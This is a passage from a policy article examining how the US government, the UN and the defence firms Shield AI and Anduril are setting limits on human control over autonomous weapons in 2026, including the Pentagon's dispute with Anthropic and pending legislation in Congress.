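The voting gives little sign of one. When the General Assembly passed its first resolution on these weapons in December 2023, Russia voted against it, China abstained and the United States voted in favour. In December 2025 the United States joined Russia in opposing a further resolution, which passed by 164 votes to 6. The other four opponents were Belarus, Burundi, Israel and North Korea, and the United Nations recorded China among seven abstentions. The mild text affirmed that international law applies to autonomous weapons and asked governments to finish drafting the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

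In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held a review conference in Geneva. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, none of them an adversary of the United States, led the push to negotiate a binding protocol. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology. The convention works by consensus, so either country could block a protocol.

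*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter from Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, gives the most detailed account. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text still proposed negotiating an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both the reference to negotiating and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 both were gone. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, 2026) also reported that advocacy groups blamed Russia for most of the obstruction and said that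 both Russia and the United States want fewer limits on developing these weapons.

If Russia were trying to trick the West into accepting limits, it probably would not have spent a week in Geneva blocking negotiations on them. It may still want to slow Western weapons programmes by other means, and public votes would not reveal a covert influence operation.

### Elected government and the dispute with Anthropic

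Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for mass surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation it usually reserves for firms from hostile countries. Luckey told the New York Post that such decisions should be "in the hands of the people", and that anyone who wants a defence company to go beyond what the law and elected leaders require wants a "corporatocracy" (Angelo, 2026, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*). He backed the designation and told Axios that he would have gone further (*Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic*, 2026).

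This argument has some merit, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. If the armed forces depended on two or three suppliers, those suppliers' executives could decide which wars the country was able to fight. People who approve of Anthropic's limits might dislike those set by another company.

But declining to sell something is different from deciding what the government may do. After Anthropic refused, OpenAI and xAI reached agreements with the Pentagon, so the military could get its AI elsewhere. Luckey also had a stake in the dispute. Thubron noted that Anduril and OpenAI had announced a partnership on counter-drone technology in December 2024.

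Luckey compared the dispute to Google's withdrawal in 2018 from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who had run Maven, was more sympathetic to Anthropic than he had been to Google. *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes him as saying that "they're not trying to play cute here". Two months after making the comparison, Luckey told the Hoover Institution that the AI in chatbots is radically different from the AI that flies a fighter. He was answering people who fear that weapons will behave as erratically as chatbots do, but his distinction also gives Anthropic some technical support, because Anthropic makes the kind of AI used in chatbots.

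"The people" have also had little say so far. The main American rules are in a directive that the Defense Department wrote for itself, so deferring to elected government on this question mostly means deferring to the Pentagon, which is also Anduril's customer.

Luckey accepts that some work needs close public supervision. He told the Hoover Institution that no private company should research biological weapons on its own and then sell the defences, because sooner or later "someone is gonna follow the incentive". Any company that vouches for the decisions its own weapons make faces a weaker form of the same problem. Luckey seems to know this. In the same interview he said "Don't trust me", pointed out that he makes billions from arms, and advised worried listeners to ask the Air Force unit testing the FQ-44 Fury. Its crews can say whether the aircraft does what they expect, but they have no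 special authority on whether a machine should be allowed to choose whom to kill.

If Congress required a person to approve every strike, Luckey's principle would oblige Anduril to comply. Until then, the principle gives the company little guidance because the directive leaves so much open. Anduril also chooses what to build, pays for the development itself, and sells the result to the government afterwards. By the time an official reviews one of its weapons, the company's engineers may already have settled much of what the software can decide by itself.

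## What each company has committed to and what its products do

Neither founder's public statements legally prevent his company from selling a weapon that chooses whom to kill. Tseng's "always" still has some value, because employees, investors and reporters can hold him to it, and Shield AI has republished the interview in which he said it. But he presents the rule as the Pentagon's, and he has not said what Shield AI would do if the Pentagon wanted something else. Luckey has made no comparable promise. He thinks elected government should set the limits, so Anduril's limits would change whenever the government changed its own.

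### What the companies have put in writing

Shield AI's closest thing to a published policy is an essay by its general counsel, Jim Carlson, a former Marine attack helicopter pilot. In *AI Engineering and the Ethics of War*, Carlson (2023) wrote that the company focused on keeping drones useful when an enemy jams them, "not on automating lethality". He relied on Directive 3000.09 and, above all, the law of war to govern weapons. The law of war requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and not to put civilians at risk out of proportion to the military need. Carlson did not promise that a person would approve each strike.

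Carlson also made an argument much like Luckey's, fifteen months before the Pepperdine talk. Today's guided munitions can follow a laser or fly to a coordinate, but do little else. He imagined one that an operator could order to hit a certain spot only if it confirmed that an enemy military vehicle was there, and otherwise to abort. Giving up such software to keep more human control, he wrote, would be like taking the laser guidance off a Hellfire missile and making the pilot do all the aiming, and "civilians are likely to pay the price". The essay predates Tseng's statements that a person will always decide, so the company may have taken a firmer position since.

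If Anduril has a written policy on lethal decisions, it is not easy to find. The closest thing to one is a pair of remarks by its chief executive, Brian Schimpf. Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which he said that once an Altius drone has found a potential target, its operator must decide whether to attack or abort. A year later he said that Anduril wanted to make human decision-makers more accountable. The first remark describes a product and the second an aim, and neither limits what Anduril may build next.

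Other companies have been more specific. Skydio, a drone maker whose executive testified alongside Tseng in 2024, promises in its published principles not to put weapons on its drones and to "oppose fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". Skydio could rewrite its principles, but anyone could tell if it put a weapon on a drone.

A contract could bind a company or its customer more firmly, but the Pentagon has been moving against contracts that let suppliers limit how it uses AI. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered a policy under which vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to the Arms Control Association. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that troops depend on, or change it significantly without the government's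 approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects officials to turn these principles into contract requirements.

The memorandum constrains Tseng more than Luckey, because the White House has in effect turned Luckey's view of who should set the limits into a purchasing rule. Shield AI could still sell the Pentagon software that waits for a person's approval before it attacks, because the Pentagon would know what it was buying. The company's position would be much weaker if it kept the power to switch Hivemind off when a commander removed the approval step, or if its licence banned removing that step.

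That leaves the directive, which officials inside the Defense Department enforce. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (October 2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone or would go through the senior review. The public would therefore have trouble telling whether the Pentagon reviews every weapon that needs it or none of them.

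### One aircraft, two companies' software

In February 2026, Shield AI's Hivemind and Anduril's Lattice software flew the same aircraft on the same day. The aircraft was Anduril's YFQ-44A, the prototype of the FQ-44 Fury, one of the uncrewed jets in the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme. According to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026), the jet took off and flew itself to a set point, where Hivemind took over and carried out a series of test tasks. Lattice then took over and repeated them before the jet landed. Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) reported that Hivemind had handled mission changes mid-flight. Anduril listed weapons integration among the steps still to come.

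The swap worked because the jet divides the job of a pilot into parts:

1. A human supervisor, usually the pilot of a crewed fighter nearby, gives the jet a task and can change it. In a 2025 trial with a different uncrewed jet, an F-22 crew did this on a tablet.
2. Mission autonomy software, either Hivemind or Lattice, works out how to carry out the task, including the route, the tactics and how to coordinate with other aircraft.
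3. Anduril's flight control software keeps the jet in the air and makes it go where the mission software wants.

A government-owned technical standard connects the mission software to the aircraft, so the Air Force can replace one company's software with another's without redesigning the jet.

None of this shows who decides to fire. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reported that the aircraft are to carry out strikes, reconnaissance and jamming "with minimal direction" from the pilots they accompany. The U.S. Air Force's announcement of the production orders, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, called the jets "semi-autonomous". Applied to a weapon, that term means that a person selects the targets, but the announcement also used it for the way the jets fly, and it did not say who authorises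 the release of weapons. In May 2024, after riding in an F-16 flown by AI, Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, told the Associated Press that there would always be human oversight when such systems use weapons, although he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch them. Oversight could mean a human in the loop or only on the loop.

*Compliance by Design I*, a legal analysis from the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy, is clearer about Lattice. It says that on the YFQ-44A, the software breaks an operator's intent into tasks but "only proposes actions" and does not itself authorise or carry out lethal force. The analysis calls this a "human-on-the-loop" design, but if a person must authorise the force, the human is in the loop for firing and on the loop only for flying. This is an outside account rather than an Air Force rule. The Air Force could change the arrangement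 without buying a new aircraft, because it has made the software easy to replace.

A person who approves a proposal also depends on the information behind it. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer reported that on the first day of the American campaign against Iran, a missile hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, most of them young girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker argued that Maven, the military's AI targeting system, had picked the school because of outdated information. The site had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but no longer was by 2016. The New Yorker reported that a person needed four clicks to go from identifying a target with Maven to destroying it. If Baker is right, requiring a person to make those clicks did not protect the school from the error.

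In June 2026 the Air Force ordered Anduril's FQ-44 and a rival aircraft, General Atomics' FQ-42, into production. It plans to buy more than 150 of them by the end of the decade and eventually wants about 1,000. It is buying the mission software separately, from a pool of six companies. Anduril, Shield AI and RTX Collins Aerospace won the first options and have six months to improve their products, in a round that should end in mid-December. The Air Force will then keep one or two of them for another six months and choose a main supplier by the summer of 2027. Anduril's jets may well fight using Shield AI's Hivemind software. Whichever company wins, the Air Force will decide what a person must approve, and the supplier's own principles will matter much less.

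The way the Air Force pays may matter more, because it will pay the full licence fee only if the software gives crews what they need. It will judge this partly by their feedback and the software's performance in combat. Halldale Group's *Air Force Awards Contract for Autonomous Aircraft Software* describes Shield AI's part of the work as getting several aircraft to operate together "under human supervision" while reducing the operator's workload. Pilots who are busy fighting may prefer software that requires their approval less often, including before it fires.

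### When the link drops

Some strike drones can finish an attack after losing their data link if a person has already picked the target. According to Just Security, early versions of the Switchblade 600, an attack drone made by the American company AeroVironment, could pursue a selected target without a data link, although operators flew them by hand until the final dive.

Accounts of Anduril's Altius differ on how much control the operator has. Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop". Schimpf said in 2023 that the operator has to approve each attack, so an Altius that loses its link before getting approval should not attack. But in 2024 NPR described an Altius that hunts for tanks without any guidance after take-off, so its software may be picking the target.

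Both accounts may be true, but of different missions. Just Security concludes that the Altius could be an autonomous weapon, but that its users reportedly run it as a semi-autonomous one. If so, a person stays in charge of an Altius strike in large part because procedure requires it, and a commander can change that procedure far more quickly than a company can redesign a drone.

Shield AI's closest equivalent is the Hornet interceptor that it flew with Destinus in Spain in June 2026. Hivemind made the final manoeuvre on the operator's command, so the link was evidently working at that point. The test doesn't show what the software would have done if jamming had cut the link before the command. It might have worked like the munition Carlson imagined, where the operator picks a place and a kind of target before launch and the software decides whether what it detects there matches. The larger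 the place, the less the operator has chosen the target, as with Hivemind's "operator-defined parameters".

### The rules in Washington

Both founders rely on American policy, which has been unsettled all year. In March, Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* argued that Hegseth's January memo on AI had "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. That probably overstates the memo's effect. The White House ordered an update to the directive that contains the requirement in June, which it would be unlikely to do if the memo had already made the directive ineffective, and in July Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* still described the requirement as existing policy. But the memo could weaken the requirement in practice by telling the department to adopt AI faster,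 which Human Rights Watch also criticized.

The White House gave the Pentagon until 3 September to issue the new directive. No new version seems to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules. In a June letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze the dangers. He worried about friendly fire, and about enemies tricking systems that the military had rushed into service (Gallego, 2026).

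Some people still mistakenly believe that the directive requires a human in the loop. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a statement that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop".

The Pentagon can revise a directive without asking Congress, so a law would be harder to change. The proposal that has advanced furthest is in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, which the Armed Services Committee approved 18 to 9 in June. The Arms Control Association traces most of the wording to a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, with substantial parts added from an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly that drew much of the attention. The proposal would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement and define the phrase more fully. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control,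 and the system would have to keep records of how it selected targets. A person would not have to approve each strike, and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Kelly voted against the bill as a whole, partly because of its cost.

Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act, introduced the same month, would make a commander accountable for "each engagement or class of engagements" (U.S. Senate, *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, 2026), so one decision could cover many strikes. Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout* describes the bill as stricter than that, saying it would give a human commander the final say on anything an autonomous weapon does.

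Under another clause in the act, which bears on drones like the Altius, an uncrewed weapon that loses contact must not attack individual targets, groups, or "general classes or specific types of targets" that an operator has not already selected. Read literally, this would let an operator select Russian tanks as a class before launch and leave the drone to hunt for them after losing its link. Schiff may have meant something narrower, since elsewhere the act follows the directive and does not count a model of tank as a specific target group.

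In July three members of the House, including Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. Jacobs had raised the accuracy of AI in strikes at the 2024 hearing. Beyer said that no machine should have the power "to decide to kill a human being on its own", which is very nearly Tseng's principle. But according to Axios, the bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", so oversight alone would be enough. For the first five years, commanders would also have to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI. That would help in a case like the Iranian school only if the other source was up to date. The bill exempts missile defence.

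Like the directive, these measures cover what the Pentagon buys and uses, so they would do little to govern how Shield AI's foreign customers choose targets.

The defence bill is the most likely way for any of this to become law, but the House version leaves more to the Pentagon than the Senate version does. On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include firm limits, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. POGO, a group that monitors government spending, has since described the bill as "almost done". Meanwhile, the Pentagon is going ahead with a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants in operation by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the officials in charge wrote that the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers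 if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

It is unclear whether either company supports or opposes any of these measures. *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists advocacy groups as supporters, but no arms makers. If Shield AI's customers already have a person decide on every strike, the company would lose little by backing a law that required it, and the rule would then remain even if the Pentagon changed its policy. Luckey's principle gives Anduril no reason to ask for such a law.
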